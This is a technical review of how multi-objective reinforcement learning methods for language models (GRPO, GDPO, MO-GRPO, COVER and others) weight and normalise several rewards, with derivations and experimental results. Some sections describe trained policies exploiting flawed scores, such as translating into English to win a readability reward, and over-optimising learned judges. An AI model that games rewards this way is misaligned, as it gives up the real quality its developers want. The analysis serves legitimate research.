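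GRPO's division does affect how groups compare. *GDPO* gives a small example in which the policy writes two answers to a prompt, and each answer passes or fails two tests. Each answer's total reward is therefore 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the sample standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer passes both tests instead, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, so the better answer earns no more credit for passing both tests than for passing one. Totals of 1 and 2 also give −0.71 and 0.71, and ties give zero.

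With weights of 80 to 20 on quality and conciseness, the same arithmetic gives the following advantages for the winning answer.

| How the winner differs from the other answer | GRPO | Without division | Each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on quality only | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Better on conciseness only | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Better on both | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Better on quality, worse on conciseness | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

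Under GRPO, a pair of answers that differs only in conciseness changes the policy as much as a pair that differs only in quality. The weights matter only when the goals conflict, where they determine which answer scores higher. Even then, weights of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 produce the same advantages.

Larger groups reduce this effect, but a weight can still cancel out in them. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, considers groups in which every attempt at a task fails, so the main reward is constant and only a small extra reward varies. The coefficient on the extra reward multiplies both the deviations from the average and the standard deviation, so dividing one by the other cancels it. The proof assumes that no other term varies as much.

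Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks with a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of similar size, and in all three runs the success rate ended at 1% or lower. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level reached without the extra reward. For the summariser, a 20% weight on conciseness therefore produces as large an update as a 100% weight on posts where the sampled summaries tie on quality. Wang's extra reward came from fixed rules, so this distortion can occur without a learned reward model.

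A different objection to summing first, that it loses information, is less convincing. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to caption images, extends the *GDPO* example to continuous rewards. It proves that if the other answers in the group stay fixed, every combination of rewards with the same total gets the same advantage. But a user who makes one point of quality worth four points of conciseness has said that two summaries differing by exactly that exchange are equally good, so they should tie. Normalising each reward first also reduces an answer to one number and so produces ties, but at an exchange rate that depends on how much each reward varies within the group.

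*GDPO* also claims, wrongly when the weights are equal, that normalising each reward separately gives non-zero advantages when three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. The answers' totals tie, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Separate normalisation does give non-zero advantages for each reward, but the second set is the exact negative of the first, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

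### Low variance makes learning slow

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when reward variance is low. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt. The main theorem gives a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This limit is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. Training slows because the gradient of the expected reward shrinks as the variance falls. The higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot quickly increase.

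A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the answers that the policy tends to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training on such a model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, even compared with training on a model that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model could, for example, place one very good answer far above the rest and misrank everything else.

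These proofs assume infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, and the result about accuracy also treats the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for each answer. They also cover only a single reward. In a weighted sum, a large spread in conciseness can keep the total variance high while quality hardly varies, so the time limit for the sum gives little information about quality. The gradient argument still applies, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so a goal with little variance contributes little to it. GRPO's division enlarges a small gradient, but it enlarges the whole sum, so it doesn't help quality relative to conciseness.

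Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one language model's answers and nearly equal rewards to another's. Starting from a different reference model can therefore change the balance between quality and conciseness, even if the preference weights and reward models stay the same. For example, a strong summariser might write uniformly good summaries of very different lengths, and early training would then mostly adjust length.

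### How a heavily weighted goal can get worse

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition for the direction in which each goal moves. They consider an update that multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales, where $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ is a small step size. To first order, the new probability of an answer is its old probability times $1 + \eta(s - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The expected value of reward $m$ therefore changes by

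$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_m] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big] + O(\eta^2), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

where the second equation holds for a weighted sum. A goal improves if answers with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that goal. It gets worse if they tend to score lower. The correlation that Ichihara and colleagues study is this same covariance divided by two standard deviations.

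With two goals whose rewards have a correlation of $\rho$, the covariance for goal 1 is $\sigma_1(w_1\sigma_1 + \rho\, w_2\sigma_2)$. It is negative when

$$\rho < -\frac{w_1\sigma_1}{w_2\sigma_2}$$

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 80%, and conciseness has a standard deviation of 5 and a weight of 20%. Training then lowers quality if the correlation between the two is below −0.8, as it is when better summaries are much longer on nearly every post. If the standard deviations were equal, the correlation would have to be below −4, which is impossible, so training would never lower quality to first order.

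Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that gives only two answers, one good and one bad as judged by a single goal. Let $p$ be the probability of the bad answer. Each update adds $\eta(s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{good}})$ to its log-odds. If the combined score favours the bad answer, the log-odds rise by the same amount every time and $p$ approaches 1. The covariance in this case is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = p(1-p)(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}})$$

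The two earlier summaries fit this pattern. The long one scores 2.0 on quality and the short one 1.0. With the stretched conciseness model, their weighted sums at 80 to 20 are 0.8 and 2.0, respectively. If the policy starts by writing each half the time, the covariance between quality and the sum is 0.25 × 1.0 × (−1.2) = −0.3. At $\eta = 0.1$, the law predicts that average quality falls by 0.030 in one update, and the exact calculation agrees to three decimal places. At $\eta = 1$, the short summary's probability rises from 50% to 77%, 92% and then 97% over three updates, and average quality drops from 1.5 towards 1.0.

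With correct scaling, the sums are 1.4 and 1.1. The covariance for quality becomes positive, at 0.075, so training raises quality. The covariance for conciseness is now negative, at about −0.19, so conciseness declines, but the user asked for that decline by choosing these weights. A negative covariance shows that a goal is declining, but telling whether the weights have failed also requires comparing the loss with the intended exchange rate.

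The law covers only one small update. The covariances can change sign as the policy changes, so a goal may improve early in training and decline later. The law also assumes that the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately, but a neural network that changes one answer usually changes others. Lu and Jiang extend the result to algorithms such as GRPO that clip updates (ignore changes beyond a set limit), provided clipping removes little enough of the gradient. Their experiments include clear declines in goals whose covariance was almost never negative, so the law does not fully explain what happens over a full training run.

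### Normalising each reward before applying the weights

If unequal spreads cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to equalise them. Ichihara and colleagues normalise each reward within the group and then add the results, a method they call MO-GRPO:

$$A^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_i - \bar{r}_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They leave unequal weights to future work. *GDPO* includes the weights and then normalises once more over the whole batch of prompts:

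$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\frac{r_i - \bar{r}_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \hat{A} = \frac{A - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The second step keeps the size of the update stable when a developer adds more rewards. It divides every answer's advantage by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between goals.

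Ichihara and colleagues prove that when $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the MO-GRPO advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards. Weighting the two rewards 80 to 20 changes the correlations to 0.97 and 0.24, a ratio of four to one, regardless of how much each reward originally varied.

This balance is partly lost when there are three or more goals and some of them overlap. Suppose a developer splits quality into coherence and accuracy, whose scores correlate at 0.9, and keeps conciseness as an uncorrelated third goal. With equal weights, the general form of the theorem gives correlations with the combined reward of 0.87 for both coherence and accuracy, but 0.46 for conciseness. Normalising gives the rewards equal spread but doesn't correct for counting what coherence and accuracy share twice.

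The strongest argument for the method is an invariance result. If a reward model returns $a_i r_i + b_i$ instead of $r_i$, with $a_i$ positive, both constants cancel under MO-GRPO and GDPO:

$$\frac{(a_i r_i + b_i) - (a_i \bar{r}_i + b_i)}{a_i \sigma_i} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Ichihara and colleagues show that rescaling one reward can reverse how GRPO and Dr. GRPO rank two answers.

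Because a group contains answers to only one prompt, the result still holds if $a_i$ and $b_i$ differ from prompt to prompt. Normalising within the group therefore needs no extra labels to correct even the conciseness model whose scale was 1 on half the posts and 7 on the rest. Non-linear errors remain, because they change the relative distances between the answers' scores in the group.

### What the weights mean after normalising

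The same operation that removes errors of scale also removes real differences of scale, which is the dilemma that Rownak and colleagues described. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, derive the exact sensitivity of an answer's advantage to its own score, taking into account that changing one score also shifts the group's average and spread:

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial r_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}\left(1 - \frac{1}{G} - \frac{A_i^2}{G}\right)$$

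where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $A_i$ is the answer's normalised score on goal $i$. In a large group the bracket is close to 1 for most answers. The weights therefore apply in units of the current policy's spread.

Pass-or-fail rewards show how much dividing by the standard deviation can shift the weights. Suppose the policy writes 16 summaries, each of which passes or fails a quality check and a length limit. If half the summaries fail a check, the sample standard deviation is 0.52 and the normalised gap between pass and fail is 1.9. If only one fails, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the gap is 4.0. So when half the summaries fail on quality but only one breaks the length limit, stated weights of 80 to 20 act as about 66 to 34 in the original rewards. If the failure rates are reversed, they act as about 89 to 11. If all 16 summaries meet the limit, length has no effect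 on the update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the effect grows with group size. When a single answer differs from the rest, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages nearly threefold in a group of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that with a single pass-or-fail reward and very large groups, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the pass rate $p$. This is because dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the gradient of $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that in finite groups, GRPO also optimises an increasing function of the pass rate.

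With a single goal, an increasing function leaves the order of outcomes on each prompt unchanged. With several goals, it changes the trade-off. Normalising each reward and then weighting it maximises the average over prompts of

$$\sum_i w_i \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_i(x)}$$

Raising a pass rate from 90% to 100% adds 3.2 times as much to this sum as raising it from 50% to 60%. By contrast, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that subtracting the average reward without dividing by the spread maximises the mean pass rate. Weights of 80 to 20 then make one percentage point on quality worth four on length throughout training. Pass-or-fail rewards already share a unit, so dividing by the spread removes a trade-off that had a clear meaning.

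The extra emphasis on nearly mastered goals can make GDPO rank a less correct answer above a more correct one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) construct an example in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, using a group in which almost every answer already has the right format. Normalising each reward separately enlarges the small remaining differences in format enough to change the ranking. Their remedy multiplies each weight by the share of the reward's range that the policy has yet to gain, raised to a chosen power. This directs training to where there is most room for improvement, but it moves the weights further from those the user set. If quality has reached 90% of its range and conciseness 50%, a power of 1 changes weights of 80 and 20 to 44 and 56.

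Small differences may also be noise. If 16 summaries are equally good, a learned quality model will still give them slightly different scores. Normalising enlarges these differences to the same spread as real ones and gives them 80% of the weight. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves for a single reward that the random error in GRPO's gradient has a lower bound that, other things being equal, is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Summing the rewards before normalising avoids the problem when conciseness varies, because the differences in quality stay small relative to those in conciseness. The small influence of a low-variance reward in an unnormalised sum is therefore sometimes a fault, but it helps when that reward's differences are mostly noise.

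Conflict between the goals also makes updates smaller when the rewards are normalised separately. GRPO's advantages always have a variance of 1 within a group, while for two separately normalised rewards the variance is $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2\rho w_1 w_2$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the typical advantage has a size of 0.98 when the rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and 0.63 when the correlation is −0.9. Jiang and colleagues prove that separate normalisation never gives a larger mean squared advantage than GRPO, and count the smaller advantages as a gain in stability. The drawback for the user is that the weights matter most on the prompts where the goals conflict most, and those prompts produce the smallest updates. Normalising over the batch doesn't correct this, because it divides by the same number on every prompt.

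### Which quantity to hold fixed

Some newer methods return to the original weighted sum and change only the divisor. Jiang and colleagues argue that high variance signals something to learn, so they multiply the weight on each normalised reward by that reward's standard deviation, then rescale the weights to sum to one. The standard deviations cancel, which leaves the original weighted sum divided by $\sum_j w_j\sigma_j$. CorrGRPO, by Hu and colleagues, divides the same sum by the square root of the sum of all correlations between rewards. Correlations have no units, so a reward with a large scale can't dominate this divisor.

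The table compares how much one extra point on goal $i$ adds to an answer's advantage when the group's statistics stay fixed. It leaves out GDPO's division over the batch, which affects all goals equally.

| Method | Advantage per point on goal $i$ | If one reward model's scores become four times as large | If only one goal varies in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum without division (Dr. GRPO) | $w_i$ | Balance changes | Its weight still applies |
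| GRPO | $w_i/\sigma$ | Balance changes | Its weight cancels |
| GDPO | $w_i/\sigma_i$ | Balance stays the same | Its weight still applies |
| DVAO | $w_i/\sum_j w_j\sigma_j$ | Balance changes | Its weight cancels |
| CorrGRPO | $w_i/\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}\rho_{jk}}$ | Balance changes | Its weight still applies |

GDPO is the only method in the table that is unaffected by the scale of a learned reward model, and the only one under which the exchange rate between two scores changes from prompt to prompt. These properties are linked because the scores in one group don't show whether a small spread comes from a compressed scale or from answers that really are alike. A method that uses only those scores to correct for a compressed scale therefore also magnifies the small differences between similar answers.

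Telling the two apart requires information from outside the group, such as a calibration on a reference set of answers. If training then uses the weighted sum without further division, the exchange rate stays fixed. Ichihara and colleagues found that, in a translation task, fixed calibration avoided the failure they had seen with GRPO, as MO-GRPO did. They concluded that a reasonable reward scale mattered more than normalising every group.

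Their data also show how much a mismatched reference set can matter. Accuracy scores for one model's translations had a standard deviation of 0.047 on speech and 0.093 on social media posts. A developer who calibrated on speech would give accuracy about twice the intended influence on social media posts, if the wider spread there reflected only a stretched scale. If those translations really did vary more in accuracy, it would be correct to keep the difference.

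## Experiments with fixed weights: which objective wins

A reward that varies more has more influence on each update, but the combined effect of many small updates is hard to predict, so only full training runs can show which objective dominates. Ichihara and colleagues gave several rewards equal weight and trained with GRPO, with Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, and with their own MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward first.

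The simplest test of MO-GRPO involves no language model. A small neural network repeatedly chooses among 50 options, each with a hidden value. Three rewards add noise to that value, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also subtracts a tenth of the first reward. Over 5,000 steps and five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

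This test is a poor measure of trade-offs because, on average, all three rewards are highest for the same option. The methods differ in how much noise affects them. While the network is still equally likely to choose each option, the real differences between options are about 0.3 times the size of the noise in the plain sum and about 2.3 times in the normalised sum. Normalising helped because the most variable reward was also the least informative.

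### Readable Japanese that was not Japanese

The two objectives do conflict in the translation experiments. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned score for how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, which scores how easy Japanese text is to read. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model on both accuracy and readability. The table also lists the sum of the two rewards.

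| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 42.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 68.4% |
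| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |

Under GRPO, Llama's outputs became much more readable and less accurate, and some were no longer in Japanese. In one example, Llama paraphrased the English source in simple English. The paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while MO-GRPO's Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69.

With equal weights, the English paraphrase wins by 1.56 to 1.09. GRPO also reached the highest sum on all three models, including Qwen. GRPO therefore did better than MO-GRPO when the weights are applied literally to the raw scores. The problem is that the two scores have different scales. Failing to translate at all lowers the BLEURT score by only about 0.12. Across Llama's translations in four domains, the standard deviation of readability was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of accuracy. Neither score comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model.

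Larger groups of sampled answers made the imbalance worse. When Ichihara and colleagues raised the group size from 2 to 6, Sarashina's readability under GRPO rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Under MO-GRPO, both scores changed by no more than 0.01. The effect of GRPO also depended on the base model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.02 in accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained readability without losing accuracy.

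### Variance or a faulty score?

A readability score that rewards English text is faulty regardless of its variance. Ichihara and colleagues separated this flaw from the effect of variance in a second task, translation into Chinese, where the readability score also rewarded English. Under GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% under MO-GRPO. The researchers then added a large penalty to the score for any output not in Chinese.

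| Training | Not Chinese, original score | Not Chinese, patched score | Win rate, original score | Win rate, patched score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

The patch cut MO-GRPO's lead over GRPO from 38.5 percentage points to 2.5 without reducing the variance of the readability score, which still fluctuated more than accuracy. So most of the damage here came from the flaw, and the high variance made training exploit it more. Normalising reduced the pressure on the faulty score, but the method cannot detect which score is faulty. If the flaw had been in the less variable reward, normalising would have increased the pressure on it.

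A third experiment combined a learned reward model for general instructions, which tends to give long answers higher scores, with a rule that rewards answers close to a reference length. The learned model won under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. GRPO raised Llama's score on it from 5.26 to 5.56 while the length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.37, and Dr. GRPO moved further in the same direction, to 5.90 and 0.34. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42.

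Ichihara and colleagues consider it optimal to stay near the starting model when two important rewards conflict. This is debatable, because equal weights define an exchange rate between the rewards, and a user who chooses them may well accept a small loss on length for a large enough gain in quality. The result does fit the earlier finding that separate normalisation produces small updates when goals conflict.

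### Over-optimising learned scores

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising while its quality, judged by a better measure, stalls or falls. With several goals, the policy gives up real quality on one for higher scores on another that reflect no real improvement, which distorts the trade-off even when the weights are correctly scaled.

One possible defence is to score several attributes at once, so that an answer can't get a high score with a single trick. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on one dataset, then optimised a policy on prompts from another, both with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and by choosing the best of up to 405 sampled answers. They measured the result with a larger "gold" reward model that the policy never trained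 on.

With separate scores for quality and length, the gold score still fell during PPO. Combining a Bradley–Terry model with a separately trained model that rated attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity kept the gold score rising under PPO. But when the researchers picked the best of many samples, this combination did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone, and they attribute this to the weak attribute model. Training both kinds of score on a shared network beat all the baselines in both tests, even when only the Bradley–Terry score guided the policy. Joint training also raised a 7-billion-parameter attribute model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 66.0 to 79.9.

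These results concern overall quality. The gold model gives a single number, and Zhang and colleagues average the attribute scores instead of letting a user weight them. Their theory also assumes that the attribute scores together correlate positively with overall preference, which is reasonable for correctness and coherence but doesn't cover two goals that a user wants to trade off against each other.

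Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, looked for exploitation one requirement at a time. A language model judged answers to medical questions against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as asking where the patient lives. During training, the reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges found that the answers satisfied less of the rubric. Fan and Yoon also took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and deleted the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

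Misplaced credit of this kind changes the effective weights. If a judge still gives credit 82% of the time when the content is missing, leaving the content out lowers the score by only 18% of the criterion's weight on average. A judge that was equally lenient on every criterion would not change the ratios between the weights. But if it were this lenient on one criterion and never wrong on another, weights of 50 to 50 would act like weights of about 15 to 85.

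### Nine ways to combine three rewards

Lu and Jiang wanted to know whether a better way of combining rewards would stop one goal from losing out to the others. They avoided learned preference models, and their main experiment used simple rules to compute three rewards for solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution received a separate 1 or 0 for having a correct answer, for having a clear step-by-step format, and for being shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

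The researchers compared nine methods, five that combine rewards and four that combine gradients. They counted interference when one goal fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range while another improved. On two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak by at least 0.10, and by as much as 0.42, under every method except PAMA, which learned almost nothing. With the same training procedure on Qwen3-1.7B, only linear weighting showed interference, with a fall of 0.20, and seven of the other eight methods improved all three goals. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Clipped GRPO updates gave a similar pattern.

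Ordinary instability does not fully explain the fall in accuracy, because Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone but at 0.359 when trained on all three goals with equal weights. Its responses averaged 505 tokens (words or parts of words) in the first case and 113 in the second.

The loss of accuracy is consistent with the equal weights. The three final scores add up to 2.32 after training on all three objectives and 2.03 after accuracy-only training, so the less accurate model is better by those weights. The comparison is only approximate, because each run measures conciseness against the average length of its own past responses. This rule also has no stopping point, because the average falls as responses get shorter, and a response then has to be even shorter to earn the reward.

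Lu and Jiang's summarisation experiment gave equal weight to conciseness, coverage (how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the output) and faithfulness (how much of the output's wording matches the reference). Under linear weighting, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054, but faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794 because a few matching words are enough to score well. The sum of the three scores rose from 1.40 to 1.79, so the weighted objective improved even though few users would want a four-token summary. The experiment used no learned reward model.

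### COVER raises the weight of a goal that falls behind

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, builds on their result that a goal improves when its reward has a positive covariance with the score that drives the update. For each goal $m$, COVER measures the covariance between its reward and the advantage actually applied after clipping. It keeps a moving average $\bar c_m$ and compares it with a target $c_m^*$. If the average is below the target, the weight $\lambda_m$ rises:

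$$\lambda_m \leftarrow \lambda_m \exp\big(\eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m)\big)$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weights themselves never fall, although a goal's share falls when another weight rises. If every goal meets its target, training continues as linear weighting with the current weights.

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, COVER's best setting raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, and accuracy ended 0.101 below its peak instead of 0.149. This required a covariance target of 0.40, far above the usual range of 0.05 to 0.16. COVER therefore raised the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33% of the total to 74%. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and responses grew from 116 tokens to 189. With a target of 0.15, which is within the usual range, final accuracy was 0.351, no better than with linear weighting.

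At the setting that worked best, then, COVER acted as a steady increase in the weight on accuracy. Lu and Jiang came close to testing whether a fixed higher weight would have done as well. On an instruction-following task, they compared COVER with its own average weights held fixed. COVER followed the instructions' constraints better (0.714 against 0.676) but scored lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764), so the timing of the weight changes affected the results but did not improve both goals.

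COVER also handles sudden collapses poorly. In the summarisation task, it raised the weight on coverage to 68% of the total, but the coverage score still ended at 0.053. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but a target of 0.40 lowered accuracy to 0.160 by step 210, about half the level under linear weighting.

### Protecting a goal by overriding the user

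A user who sets equal weights and gets a model trained with 74% of the weight on accuracy may prefer the result, but the weights they set no longer describe how the model was trained. Every scheme that raises the weight of a neglected goal has this problem. How serious it is depends on whether the weights express what the user wants or are only a means to another end.

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge other models' answers, with rewards for correct verdicts, useful discussion, efficiency and format. Its method, AdaReward, sets a target for each reward. Within set limits, it raises the weight of a reward that is below its target and, more slowly, lowers the weight of one that is above. Adaptive weights raised accuracy on RewardBench from 87.45% to 89.98% under GRPO, and from 89.74% to 91.33% under *GDPO*'s separate normalisation. The weights here are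 a means of training the judge. Its users don't care how much the format reward counted, so changing that weight doesn't override a preference they set.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats users who state their preferences as a separate case. It keeps their weights fixed and multiplies the whole weighted sum by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest model extends the Pareto front found so far. The factor is the same for every answer, so the goals' relative weights stay the same. Under GRPO, however, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this factor. The gains reported under GRPO, such as accuracy of 0.850 against 0.832 with accuracy-focused weights, may therefore be variation between runs.

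The second version assumes that nobody has stated a preference. It starts with equal weights and updates them using each goal's gradient $\nabla J_i$:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\tau I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\tau I_k}}, \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\ \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of change. A goal gains weight if its own gradient is large or points in the same direction as the others. On mathematics problems, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, with most of the difference going to accuracy. Yet under GRPO, responses averaged 650 tokens, compared with 861 under fixed equal weights, and accuracy was about the same. These are averages over the best checkpoints of each run, not results for one final model. The advantage also didn't carry over to Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Lu and Jiang found final accuracy of 0.361 with this kind of reweighting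 and 0.359 without it.

MetaRubric takes a middle course by letting the weights change while preserving their order. It sorts criteria into four classes, from nice-to-have to contraindication, and gives each class a base weight $\omega_h$. Within a class, criteria that behave alike when a fact in the prompt changes form a group $g$ with an adjustment $\tau_g$:

$$w_k = \omega_h e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar L)$$

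Here $L_g$ is the policy's error rate on the group, $\bar L$ is the average error rate, and $\eta$ is a step size. A group gains weight when the policy's error rate on it is above average. Fan and Yoon then limit each adjustment to the smallest gap between neighbouring classes, measured on a logarithmic scale. Among comparable criteria, they also forbid changes that would let a less important class overtake a more important one.

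This protects the ranking, but the ratios can still change a lot. Suppose the summariser's user puts quality and conciseness in neighbouring classes, with weights of 80:20. The rules would allow anything from just above 50:50 to about 98:2. Keeping the order may be enough for a doctor's list of must-haves and nice-to-haves, but not for someone who meant that one point of quality is worth four points of conciseness.

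Fan and Yoon found that freezing both the wording and the weights of the rubric lowered scores by 3.17 points on a medical conversation benchmark and 4.40 on a dental X-ray benchmark, with one training run per setting. Retraining from the start with the final rubric recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gains on these benchmarks. As with COVER, the sequence of changes seems to matter, so a single list of weights could not describe such training.

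| Method | What triggers a change | What happens to the stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, with preferences | The Pareto front grows | They stay fixed |
| Lu and colleagues, without preferences | A goal's gradient is large or agrees with the others | The user states none |
| COVER | A goal's covariance is below its target | Their ratios and order can change |
| AdaReward | A reward is above or below its target | They move within set limits |
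| MetaRubric | The policy fails some criteria more than others | Their ratios change but the order of classes stays |

### What a single setting of the weights leaves open

Equal weights are a poor test of whether training follows the user's weights, because a method that always treated the goals equally would give the same result as one that applied those weights.

Other fixed weights would remove this ambiguity, but a single outcome still isn't enough to identify the effective weights that produced it. Llama's accuracy of 0.60 and readability of 0.90 could be the right result for equal weights on the raw scores, or they could come from a scale error or unfinished training. Telling these apart requires knowing which other combinations of accuracy and readability the model could have achieved.

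An outside judge can't resolve this either, because it applies its own balance between the goals. GPT-4o-mini preferred Sarashina's GRPO translations to the untrained model's 66.0% of the time, although their accuracy had fallen from 0.66 to 0.62. It weighted the gain in readability above the loss in accuracy, but a user with weights of 80 to 20 might not. Testing whether the user's weights control the balance between accuracy and readability requires training at several weight settings, with the rewards and everything else held constant, and measuring how much the results change.

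## Experiments that vary the weights: whether behaviour follows

To judge an experiment that varies the weights, one needs to know what perfect rewards and perfect training would have produced. That depends on the shape of the Pareto front. Suppose quality $q$ and conciseness $c$ each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best level that any policy can reach. If the front is a quarter circle, $q^2 + c^2 = 1$, the weighted sum is largest at

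$$(q, c) = \frac{(w_q,\, w_c)}{\sqrt{w_q^2 + w_c^2}}$$

so weights of 80 to 20 give 0.97 for quality and 0.24 for conciseness. If the front is the straight line $q + c = 1$, the weighted sum is $0.2 + 0.6q$, which keeps growing until quality reaches 1 and conciseness 0. The table adds a front that curves inward, the arc $(1-q)^2 + (1-c)^2 = 1$ between the same two corners.

| Weights, quality to conciseness | Quarter circle | Straight line | Inward curve |
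|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.71, 0.71 | Every point ties | Either corner |
| 60:40 | 0.83, 0.55 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 80:20 | 0.97, 0.24 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 90:10 | 0.99, 0.11 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

When the front is straight, any majority weight on quality, even 51 to 49, sends the policy to the corner where quality is highest. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through such a case and shows that the points in between maximize the weighted sum only at a single weight, where they all tie. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) proves that on one benchmark, whose front is a row of evenly spaced points on a straight line, no set of weights finds more than three of the points if each weighting returns one solution.

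*Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) illustrates that no weights can select the middle stretch of a front that curves inward. A developer can still balance the two goals by mixing policies. Answering half the requests with the all-quality policy and half with the all-conciseness policy gives an average of 0.5 on both goals, compared with 0.29 on both at the midpoint of the inward curve.

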